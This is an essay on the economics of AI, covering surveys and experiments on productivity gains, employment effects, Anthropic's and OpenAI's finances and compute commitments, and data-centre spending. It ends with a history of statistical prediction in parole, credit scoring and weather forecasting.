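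METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they weren't willing to do without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, gives speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall.

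The people who gain most from AI are the hardest to recruit for a fair test because they refuse to work without it. Their refusal suggests that AI helps them a lot, but developers in the first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Speed can also be misleading when AI changes what people choose to do. A developer may finish a new feature in an hour instead of a day, but may have started it only because AI made it easy. METR (2026) therefore asks separately about increases in speed and in value in a survey it launched in May.

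### What workers do with the time

If an accountant finishes a report an hour early and takes a longer lunch, she benefits, but her firm's measured productivity does not change. Productivity rises only if she uses the hour for more or better work, or if the firm pays for fewer hours.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, conclude that Korean workers mostly spend the time AI saves them on rest. The two Bank of Korea economists surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it saved them 3.8% of their working time on average, and about half saved almost nothing. Suh and Oh also asked workers to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The economists infer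 that workers with fixed targets and salaries finish sooner and rest.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose AI makes two clerks 10% faster. One does her usual amount of work and reports that she saved time but produced no more. The other fills the time with extra work and reports more output but no time saved. Among people like these, the correlation would be negative even though AI had raised output. The correlation could therefore be near zero despite a real gain, and vague answers to both questions would also bring it closer to zero. Suh and Oh's figures on leisure are more direct evidence. Among AI users, the share of time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, well short of the 3.8% saved, so leisure probably explains only part of the missing output.

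Other answers in the survey suggest that people were still learning. More than a third of users said they produced less than before, and 40% of those said they were not yet used to the tools. A single task accounted for about 70% of the time a typical user saved.

The Bank of Korea surveyed 16,342 people in August and September 2026. AI users now saved 9.2% of their working time, or about 3.7 hours in a 40-hour week (Lee, 2026, *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive*). The correlation between time saved and the amount of work they did was still only 0.08, and the correlation with the quality of their work was 0.09. The bank advised companies to build AI into their main tasks and reorganise around it, so that staff can use the saved time for more valuable work.

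In June 2026, 56% of European workers who use AI told the European Central Bank (ECB) that they completed more work, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*. In answer to a separate question, 47% said the quality of their work had improved. The survey did not measure how much more work they completed, so the 56% could include people whose output barely rose. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the time they needed to check the AI's output.

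Checking AI output is hard to avoid as long as users cannot tell good results from bad ones. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI finished 25% faster and did better work. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. A firm that skips checking to save time may therefore make more mistakes.

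Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours, so they relied less on workers' impressions. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 28% of workers used AI daily and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Yet Imas reports that two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings, wages and recorded hours had not changed measurably, and the margin of error ruled out effects larger than 2%.

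The Danish records are good evidence that AI had neither raised workers' pay nor shortened their paid hours by the end of 2024. They cannot show whether output rose, because an employee who does 5% more work for the same salary looks the same in them as one who doesn't. Humlum and Vestergaard did find some signs of reorganisation. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, rising to 17% in firms that actively encouraged AI.

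### What executives report

Executives should be able to see a company's output more easily than workers can, but most have noticed little effect from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the past three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts the average productivity gain at 0.29%, or at most 0.1 percentage points a year.

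Like Slok's profit margins, these answers are stronger evidence against large, widespread gains than against small ones, because an executive would struggle to notice a 1% gain amid a company's normal fluctuations. Many firms also use AI too little to gain much. The executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

They expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain they reported for the previous three. About half of that would come from a 0.7% cut in employment, and the rest from higher output. The expected gain is a little under half a percentage point a year, well short of the extra point a year that would clearly be meaningful.

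Chief executives surveyed by the consultancy PwC were somewhat more positive than those in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Of the 4,454 PwC surveyed in 95 countries, 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, according to People Matters. The other 44% had seen at least one of these benefits, though only 12% had seen both. The two surveys may differ because a benefit can be real but too small to change a firm's productivity.

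Finance chiefs reported larger gains. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues asked nearly 750 of them about AI's effect on their firms and used their answers to estimate the change in revenue per worker. According to Imas, the estimated gains for 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The finance chiefs expected the effect to roughly double in 2026. They credited new products and better ways of reaching customers more than lower costs, which suggests that Acemoglu's focus on cost savings leaves out an important part of the gain.

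But when the same finance chiefs estimated the productivity gain directly, they gave much higher figures than their revenue implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue may arrive later. The finance chiefs may also be overestimating the gain, as METR's developers did. Even a correct revenue figure can overstate the benefit to the economy, because a firm may use AI to take sales from a competitor.

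Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues used data on about 12,000 firms, rather than executives' judgments, to estimate that adopting AI raised productivity at European firms by 4%. Well-run firms tend to adopt AI first, which can make it look more useful than it is. To address this, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. This method works only if nothing else that raises adoption in such firms also raises their productivity. If the 4% is right, either many executives have overlooked a substantial gain, or the firms that Yotzov and colleagues count as users do much less with AI than the adopters in Aldasoro's study.

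Field experiments on sales avoid both problems, but they cover few kinds of business. Lu Fang and colleagues ran seven between late 2023 and mid-2024, and Imas reports that customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16%, while AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser for five months. On average, neither revenue nor profit changed. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, but those that had been doing badly got 8% to 10% worse. A chatbot can lead directly to a sale by answering a shopper's question, but business advice helps only if the owner can tell which advice to follow.

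### Few firms have cut staff

A firm could also benefit from saved time by paying for fewer hours, but so far few have done so. The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries in 2026 and published its first results in December. Among employers that use AI, 39% had increased their staff over the past year and 11% had reduced it, according to Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) (AI rarely leads to layoffs). Among employers that don't use AI, 12% had reduced staff. Firms that are already growing may be more willing to try AI, so the figures don't show that it creates jobs.

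OECD's *The employment impact of AI* reports that few employers said AI played a major role in their job cuts. American firms gave similar answers in a Census Bureau survey between November 2025 and February 2026. Of those surveyed, 95.7% said AI had not changed their employment in the past six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease (figures from Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*).

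Most of these firms probably do not plan to turn saved hours into lower labour costs soon. In the OECD survey, 71% of employers that use AI expected it to have no effect on their headcount in the coming year. Those that had cut staff because of AI more often froze hiring (38%) than laid people off (28%), and another 31% did both. A hiring freeze raises productivity only as people leave and nobody replaces them, so the effect may take several years to build up. It also falls mostly on people looking for their first job. Of the employers that linked cuts to AI, 47% said beginners had suffered more than experienced staff.

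### Who gains, and whether the work changes

Experiments and surveys also differ in whom they cover. Among support agents, novices gained most. Cruces and colleagues found a similar pattern outside a company when they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss. Without AI, the more educated participants did much better than the less educated ones. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, both groups improved, but the less educated group improved more, which closed about three-quarters of the gap.

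*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that educated and well-paid people use AI most at work and report the largest time savings. More than half of workers did not use AI regularly. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. An experiment that gives everyone the same tool and a suitable task is therefore weak evidence about the average worker, who may have neither. The average firm may have one or two people whom AI has made much more productive and many whose work has hardly changed.

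Those few people usually work within a procedure designed for everyone. A programmer who writes code in half the time still has to wait for a colleague to review it. Similar bottlenecks delayed the gains from earlier technologies. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Position* that fixed targets have a similar effect. If a department must produce twelve reports a year, writing them faster does not increase its output until a manager raises the target or gives the staff other work.

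Breast-cancer screening in Sweden shows how much more a firm or hospital can gain by changing a procedure than by adding AI to the existing one. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial with 105,934 women, half had this standard screening and half had AI-supported screening, which needed a second radiologist much less often. Imas reports that the AI-supported group required 44% fewer readings, 61,248 compared with 109,692. It also had more cancers detected, 338 compared with 262, without a higher rate of false alarms. If the hospitals had kept two radiologists for every image and given each an AI assistant, they might have saved a few seconds per image.

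The Swedish hospitals could do this because they had a clear measure of success and a large trial of the new procedure. Few offices have either. The trial also shows that reliability and reorganisation depend on each other, since the hospitals could remove the second reading only because the AI had proved good enough to replace it.

### From hours saved to national output

Multiplying the share of workers who use AI by the share of working time they save gives an estimate of what these savings could mean for a whole economy.

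| Survey | Workers who use AI | Working time users save | Saving across all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, mid-2025 | 37.4% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| United States, summer 2026 | 45% | at least 5.3% | at least 2.4% |
| Euro area, 2026 | 52% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Korea, August–September 2026 | about 48% | 9.2% | about 4.4% |

The two Korean rows count people who used AI in a typical week. The published figure of 66.5% is broader, so the 48% assumes that these weekly users make up the same share of all work users as in 2025. The American row uses the lowest time savings consistent with the answers that Lazer and colleagues collected, and assumes a 40-hour week. The euro-area row combines the share of users in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) with the time saving that HumanProgress quotes from ECB economists. That saving is for the median user, and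 the average is probably higher because a few people save a lot of time.

These are savings that people report, and output will rise by less. A simple formula shows where the rest can go:

gain in output = u × h × r × w × v

Here u is the share of workers who use AI, and h is the share of their time they think they save. The other three numbers account for losses between that estimate and company results: r is the share of the saving that is real, w is the share of the real saving that goes back into work, and v is the value of an hour of that extra work compared with an average hour. Nobody has measured r, w and v for a whole economy, so the values below are only plausible guesses.

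| Euro-area example | Assumption | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Reported saving across all workers | 52% × 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Users overestimate their savings | three-quarters are real | 3.0% |
| People rest for part of the time | half goes back into work | 1.5% |
| The extra work is less valuable | worth two-thirds of an average hour | 1.0% |

Only a quarter of the reported saving reaches output in this example. The full 4% would remain if all the savings were real and all the time went into ordinary work, but nothing would be left after the second row if everyone had overestimated as much as METR's developers did in 2025. This range is wide enough that executives who see no effect and workers who say they do more could be describing the same economy.

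When workers use the time they save to do more work, the added work is worth less because people usually do their most valuable work first. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found an extreme case in book publishing, where the number of new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. They estimate that readers still gained from the wider choice, but the total value of the books did not triple. Extra work may also need extra equipment.

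Other errors make the table's estimates too low. AI users earn more than other workers on average, so an hour of their time is worth more than the figure used in the table. Measuring hours saved, like measuring cost savings as Acemoglu does, also leaves out work that nobody would have done without AI.

A gain of 1% spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026 is about 0.3 percentage points a year. Growth will stay higher only if time savings keep rising. In Korea they seem to have risen by about three percentage points in little more than a year. If a quarter of that increase reached output, it added about three-quarters of a point to the country's productivity, which would be a large effect if it continued.

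If the same quarter of saved time reached output, workers would have to save a further 16% of all working time to add one percentage point to growth every year for four years. That is more than six hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone, including bus drivers and cleaners. If firms reorganised so that half of the savings reached output, about three hours would be enough.

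## What AI companies earn and what the data centres cost

AI companies' sales are growing very fast, and one of the two leading developers, Anthropic, roughly covers its running costs. But developers and cloud companies have committed to paying for data centres for many years, while most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. The boom will last only if demand keeps growing quickly.

### Anthropic's accounts

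Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October 2026 in a prospectus for its first public sale of shares, and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue and operating results from the amended filing. The figures for computing costs come from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

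| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, which is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, including research, in the second quarter. The company attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

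Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue. According to Sacra, $94.3 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $1 billion and have the right to swap the loan for shares worth the same amount. If the shares triple in value, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion. The company records the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no money. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, so its notes became much more valuable. Its operating loss was $1.3 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

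Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.9 billion and its net loss at $60.4 billion, and attributes the difference to the same kind of revaluation.

Answering customers' requests is a fairly small part of Anthropic's costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts this cost at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue. The company spends much of the rest of its computing budget developing new models. It could make large profits for a while by stopping this research, but many customers would probably leave once a competitor had a better model.

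### How fast Anthropic's revenue must grow

By 10 November, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

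How fast revenue must grow depends on how much Anthropic needs for each dollar of computing. In the third quarter it took in $1.72 per dollar and nearly broke even. In the second quarter it took in $2.08 and made a profit. If revenue grows at a steady rate over the 17 quarters to the end of 2030, then

16.96 × (q + q² + … + q¹⁷) = m × 451.6

Here 16.96 is third-quarter revenue in billions of dollars, q is each quarter's revenue divided by the previous quarter's, and m is revenue per dollar of computing.

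| Revenue per dollar of computing | Total revenue needed by end of 2030 | Growth per year | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (pays for computing only) | $452 billion | 21% | $140 billion |
| $1.72 (third quarter, near break-even) | $777 billion | 48% | $310 billion |
| $2.08 (second quarter, profitable) | $939 billion | 58% | $400 billion |

Few large companies have grown by 48% a year for four years, but Anthropic grew by almost that much in the third quarter alone. It needs the fastest growth in the first year. To take in $1.72 for each dollar of the $70.7 billion due by September 2027, Anthropic needs revenue of about $122 billion over those twelve months, which means growing by about 25% a quarter. After that, growth of 12% a year would be enough to pay for the existing contracts. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end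 of October, a 23% rise in about three months, which is close to the required pace.

Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, which would raise these requirements. Replacing expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity would lower them.

Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. This would last a little over two years if revenue stopped growing and other costs stayed the same. In November, investors bought a record $81.3 billion of its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic would therefore survive a single bad year, but several years of slow growth could bankrupt it.

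Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. Quarterly revenue was then about an eighth of its present level, and a forecast made during such rapid growth has little past data to draw on. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, considers two explanations for the slower growth in the third quarter. Revenue may still be growing exponentially, in which case Anthropic can easily pay its bills, or demand for its programming tools may be close to saturation. Williams wrote before the amended filing, when press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, but the final figure hardly changes the analysis.

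### Who pays, and for what

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year and together provided 74% of the total. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The five largest customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Kahn mentions programming and accounting as typical uses. A developer can ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to fix a bug, and it reads the existing code, edits the files and runs tests. Sacra also describes lawyers checking contracts and financial analysts updating company models.

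The customers Anthropic already had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. This is good evidence that they find the product useful, or at least expect to, but few are obliged to keep spending. Usage charges make up 79% of revenue, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Even if all of it arrived within a year, it would cover only a fifth of the computing payments due that year.

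Some customers also compete with Anthropic. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. It could switch because several developers sell models good enough for the job.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI is in a weaker position. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company remains far from profitable. Third-quarter revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the second quarter, but the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. These figures leave out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* [OpenAI's quarterly revenue leaps nearly 50% to $10 billion, but losses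 are still widening] (金融界, 2026).

OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion between the end of September and the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. More than half of its revenue now comes from businesses, and it has begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT.

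Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. If nearly all of that is still to be paid, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by about 75% a year to match the payments, compared with 21% for Anthropic.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending even more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure at over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their annual free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

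The four companies have not yet deducted most of this spending from their profits, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Google spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, roughly $33 billion of it on servers and networking equipment that it expects to use for six years. That equipment will reduce Google's profits by about $5.6 billion a year until 2032, whether or not customers rent it.

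Gildea and Azhar (2026) calculate in *How Much Revenue Does The AI Buildout Need In 2030* that, if investment stays high, AI infrastructure will need revenue of about $1.3 trillion a year by 2030 to cover depreciation, running costs and a 15% return. That is 7.4 times the current level, or growth of about 65% a year. This is possible, since forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low so far, but a bad year would make it hard to reach. A lower return would keep the data centres running but disappoint investors.

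### How imported chips affect GDP

If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported equipment, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $25 million. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes foreign production, so the subtraction does not mean that American production fell.

The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. He leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which probably relies more on domestic suppliers. Some of the imported computers and chips also have nothing to do with AI. AI's net contribution was therefore probably positive, but AI equipment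 explains little of that quarter's 4.3% annual growth rate.

Even a large further increase in spending would add only modestly to growth. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in 2027, an increase of about $270 billion from 2026, or roughly 0.9% of American GDP. If they spent all of the increase in the United States but imported three-quarters of what they bought, as Furman assumes, it would directly add about 0.2 percentage points to growth.

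A reversal could hurt more, because share prices would probably fall too. Furman's model is roughly symmetric, so ending the construction boom and losing the AI-related share gains would reduce GDP by about 0.6%, the same amount the two had added, but more quickly.

### Whether AI displaces other investment

In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) argues that data-centre spending is crowding out nearly all other investment. When most workers have jobs and inflation is high, heavy borrowing by one industry pushes up interest rates. Higher rates discourage investment in long-lived assets, such as houses and factories, more than investment in AI chips, which lose their value within a few years. Data centres also compete with other users for electricity and memory chips, which makes cars and personal computers more expensive to produce.

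Krugman cites as evidence that investment in information technology has grown as a share of GDP since early 2023, while all other business investment has shrunk. In the 1990s technology boom, other investment rose too. He attributes the difference mainly to foreign money, which financed much of the earlier boom but has not come in on that scale this time.

Other investment could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, and Krugman's comparison cannot distinguish such declines from crowding out by AI investment. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* reports that Goldman Sachs economists do find crowding out, mainly of other technology spending and construction, but less than people commonly assume.

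Furman's simulation also suggests a limited effect on total output. After subtracting imports, the extra data-centre investment is about 0.3% of GDP, and total GDP rises by the same amount. In his model, the further spending by builders and suppliers therefore roughly offsets the spending that higher interest rates discourage. But investment in houses, factories and other machines can still fall when total output does not. If AI disappoints, the country will have given up useful investment to build too many data centres.

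### Share prices and scarce capacity

Dean Baker, an economist who has long warned of financial bubbles, sees a repeat of the late 1990s. In *Why the Bursting of the AI Bubble Would Be Good*, he finds that share prices are about as high relative to company profits as they were then, and adds that in both periods people spent more because their shares had gained value. In an October interview, *Economist Dean Baker explains why AI Bubble is starting to POP!*, Graham and Janis (2026) asked him about mounting debt and doubtful returns as warning signs. Baker thinks a bust would ultimately help the economy. That could be true if Krugman is right about crowding out, because a bust would free money and electricity for other uses.

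Some AI companies' shares are expensive. Sacra puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion, about 19 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic would take about 125 years to earn that much at its current sales and third-quarter profit margin of 15%, which leaves out the cost of share-based pay and the donation charges. Buyers of the shares are therefore paying mostly for future growth.

Investors became more cautious in the autumn. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its value, or about $500 billion, on 29 October, and Amazon's shares fell by roughly 7% that evening. Both companies had missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). By 19 November, American share indexes were at seven-month lows, yet Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares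 close 17% above IPO price*).

These falls are weak evidence that demand for AI is shrinking. Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled in a year, and investors were worried about slower growth in Google's search business as well as the cost of data centres. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% after it reported 48% growth in its cloud business.

Cloud companies say they still cannot build fast enough to meet demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Anthropic's accounts support this, because the company is unlikely to have spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity if cheaper capacity had been available.

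But a shortage shows demand only at today's prices, and some of those prices do not cover costs. OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it takes in, so investors pay for over half of what it buys. Nearly half of its costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, some of the demand for cloud computing would disappear. Anthropic's demand for cloud computing is more secure because its customers pay for most of it.

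### What revenue reveals about users

An AI company's revenue measures what customers pay, which can be far more or far less than what they gain. At the prices Sacra lists for Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, a task costs $6 if the model reads a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes 100,000. If this saves a programmer an hour that costs her employer $75, the employer gains $69, and only 8% of the benefit appears in Anthropic's revenue. If she spends the hour correcting the result instead, Anthropic still receives $6 and the employer gains nothing.

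AI companies can therefore earn high revenue while productivity barely improves. Managers may buy AI because they expect gains that never arrive, and firms may keep paying for years while they experiment. When an agent fails three times before it succeeds, the customer pays for all four attempts. Two rival firms may also use AI to compete for the same customers, with neither gaining any. Slok's finding that profit margins outside technology have not risen is compatible with all of these possibilities.

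The gains can also be much larger than the revenue. Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualised sales total about $130 billion, or roughly 0.4% of American GDP, although many of their customers are abroad. Sales figures alone cannot show whether users gained only as much as they paid, which would leave them no better off, or ten times as much, which would be enough to matter for the whole economy.

Competition moves more of the gain to users. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, money that its customers kept. Strong competition could therefore ruin investors while the firms that use AI become more productive. The end of the technology bubble brought on a recession in 2001, but American productivity kept growing quickly until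 2004. Today's equipment may be less useful after a bust, because servers last only about six years and somebody would have to pay to replace them.

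## When predictions from past data stay reliable

AI companies have signed contracts running to 2045 based on demand forecasts. Forecasters in medicine, lending, retail and meteorology have compared their predictions with outcomes for decades, and their record shows when such forecasts are reliable. The lessons are clearest when the prediction does not affect the outcome, as with the weather. Even then, models trained on past data predict very well in some fields and barely better than guessing in others.

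### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons. He made predictions by counting how many of 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

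Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a book published in 1954. In every one, a statistical formula did at least as well as the experts. Many psychologists disliked this conclusion and ran further tests. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcies. The formula clearly won in 64 and the experts in 8, while the other 64 were close. A clear win meant roughly being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The comparison favoured the experts, because in most of the studies they had more information than the formula, including everything it used.

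The formulas' advantage is modest. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put it at about 10% on average.

The formulas do not need to be good ones. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tried to predict how professors would later rate 111 graduate students. He used each student's entrance-test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. After putting the three on a common scale, he just added them up:

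score = test result + grades + selectivity

This sum correlated 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's own judgments correlated 0.19, though Dawes could compare them for only 23 of the students. A regression, which calculates the best weight for each item from past students, reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. It did worse than the plain sum because it was fitted to only half of a small sample, too little data to estimate good weights. Dawes advises having at least 15 to 20 past cases for each item in the formula. With more data, fitted weights usually do better, as Grove and Meehl found across their studies.

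Dawes argues that people are good at identifying relevant information but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each and then judged the overall severity. Their overall judgments, which weighed the features inconsistently, had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived. A formula that used the same ratings did predict survival.

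A correlation of 0.48 still leaves 77% of the variation in ratings unexplained. The formula won because the alternative was worse.

Dawes's best-known formula predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. The link was much stronger in a study in which couples rated their happiness after keeping count. Harford (2026) warns in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that keeping count may itself provoke a crisis, since one woman decided to divorce after seeing her count. A prediction of parole or survival made from a file does not carry this risk as long as nobody acts on it.

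### Credit scores

Lenders have applied the same idea on a far larger scale. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to sell credit-scoring systems, and its general-purpose FICO score appeared in 1989. A scoring model is fitted to records of past borrowers to estimate how facts such as missed payments change the odds of repayment, and those odds are then converted into points. On a typical scale, 20 more points double the odds. If 10 borrowers repay for every one who defaults at a score of 600, then 80 repay for every one who defaults at 660.

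In 2007 the Federal Reserve reported to Congress that, in a study of about 300,000 people's credit records, credit scores predicted risk in the population as a whole and in every major demographic group. Loan repayment suits statistical prediction because lenders have records of millions of similar loans and usually learn within a year or two whether a borrower pays.

Credit scores are more reliable for ranking borrowers than for predicting how many will default. Suppose 2% of high scorers and 8% of low scorers default in a normal year, and a recession doubles both figures. A lender can still use the scores to pick the safest applicants, but money set aside for normal losses will cover only half of the actual losses. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig showed in 2015 that American mortgage lenders had a similar problem before 2008, when models fitted to earlier mortgages underestimated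 later defaults. Lenders who planned to sell their loans to investors had stopped checking information about borrowers that the models didn't include.

### Weather forecasts and Lorenz's limit

Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann published the first computer weather forecasts in 1950. Forecasters measure the current state of the atmosphere and use physics equations to calculate what happens next. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in a 2015 review that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was then as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Better measurements, physics and computers contributed, and meteorologists could check every forecast within days.

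The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered why progress is so slow. In 1961 he restarted a simulation from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while and then became completely different. Small errors in such a system grow roughly exponentially. If they double every d days, a forecast stays useful for about

horizon = d × log₂(E / e)

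where e is the error in the starting measurements and E is the error at which the forecast becomes worthless. Suppose errors double every two days and start at one sixteenth of the worthless level. The forecast is then useful for eight days. Measuring the atmosphere twice as accurately extends this to ten days, and another two days would require doubling the accuracy again.

In 1969 Lorenz found an even stricter limit. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, double much faster than errors in large features, and then spread to the larger ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added two days, then one, then half a day and so on, the total gain could never exceed four days. Lorenz estimated that nobody could predict daily weather more than two or three weeks ahead, however good the instruments.

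Averages can be easier to predict than single events. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next July, but July in London will be warmer than January because the sun's position determines the seasons. Nothing comparable determines productivity growth, and one decade's rate is almost useless for predicting the next decade's.

Weather models that learn from past data now compete with physics-based models. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of global weather records. In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues reported that it beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that physics-based forecast, has run its own learned model alongside it since February 2025.

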